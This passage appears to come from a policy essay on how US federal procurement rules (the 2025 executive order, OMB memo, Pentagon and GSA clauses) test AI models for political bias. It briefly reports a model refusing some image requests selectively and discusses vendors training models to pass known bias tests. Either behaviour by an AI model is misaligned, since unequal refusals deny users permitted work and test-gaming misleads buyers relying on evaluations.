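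This argument is strong when the use is narrow and the setting is fixed. It is weaker for a general model, whose behaviour in deployment can vary between settings and over time. A programmer who builds on the API may leave out the system prompt that kept the model even-handed. Elections also raise new issues, and the model itself gets updated. A claim that the model will behave well next year is therefore a prediction about untested situations, and it needs either evidence of a disposition or a commitment to keep testing.

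The continuous monitoring that Metaxa and Engler recommend is probably best for people who care only about behaviour. Buyers who check the product every week can notice a problem soon after it appears and do not need to know what the model would do in every possible case. They depend much more on the developer's claim about the model itself if they check only once, before signing a long contract.

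### What American vendors have to show

The US government is a buyer of this kind. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed in July 2025, gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope in images users requested. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These examples involve generated content, unequal refusal and a stated opinion, so a test of only one of these would miss some of the behaviour that prompted the order.

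Under the order, agencies may buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

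The part about developers concerns intention and openness more than disposition. If a model picked up an unintended lean from its pretraining data, the developer has arguably not encoded anything on purpose. A developer who did build in a judgment can comply by disclosing it, for instance by publishing the system prompt or evaluation results.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. According to OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every agency that seeks to buy a language model must request four things from the vendor:

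- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such matters as training, known risks and test scores
- resources that help users operate the product properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

A vendor could supply all four without testing for political bias. An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, including the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. OMB gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The agency can also ask about system prompts, what the filters restrict and any changes a reseller made. But the memo sets no passing score and does not require an outside tester or a comparison with an earlier version. It also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, although researchers would look in the weights for the structure behind a disposition.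 Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

This approach makes more sense if the aim is acceptable behaviour in a particular job. OMB says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that agencies may want more documentation for public-facing models. The invented model, with its 11-point gap in essay quality, could suit the first job but be a poor choice for drafting replies to citizens. Its vendor could put the improved questionnaire score on the model card, and an agency that made only the minimum request might never learn about the essay gap.

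The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the order and the OMB memo is mandatory, but purchasing officials can adapt the template language to the risk of each purchase. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules. This procedure suits a user who has received a bad answer, but one slanted answer does not establish a pattern, and correcting it does not show that the next answer will be better.

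The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, chose a looser standard. Its June 2026 draft would have required neutral, nonpartisan models and banned vendors from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. The final clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

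The GSA clause allows better evidence than the OMB memo requires. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". If GSA kept those tests private and changed them regularly, vendors could not easily train their models to pass them.

Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases the bias of a model's outputs. To do this, a vendor needs a baseline and repeated measurements, which are the start of a proper before-and-after comparison. But the clause, as FedScoop describes it, does not name a test. The vendor of the invented model could track only the questionnaire, see a steady 52%, and have nothing to report while the gap between the model's essays grew.
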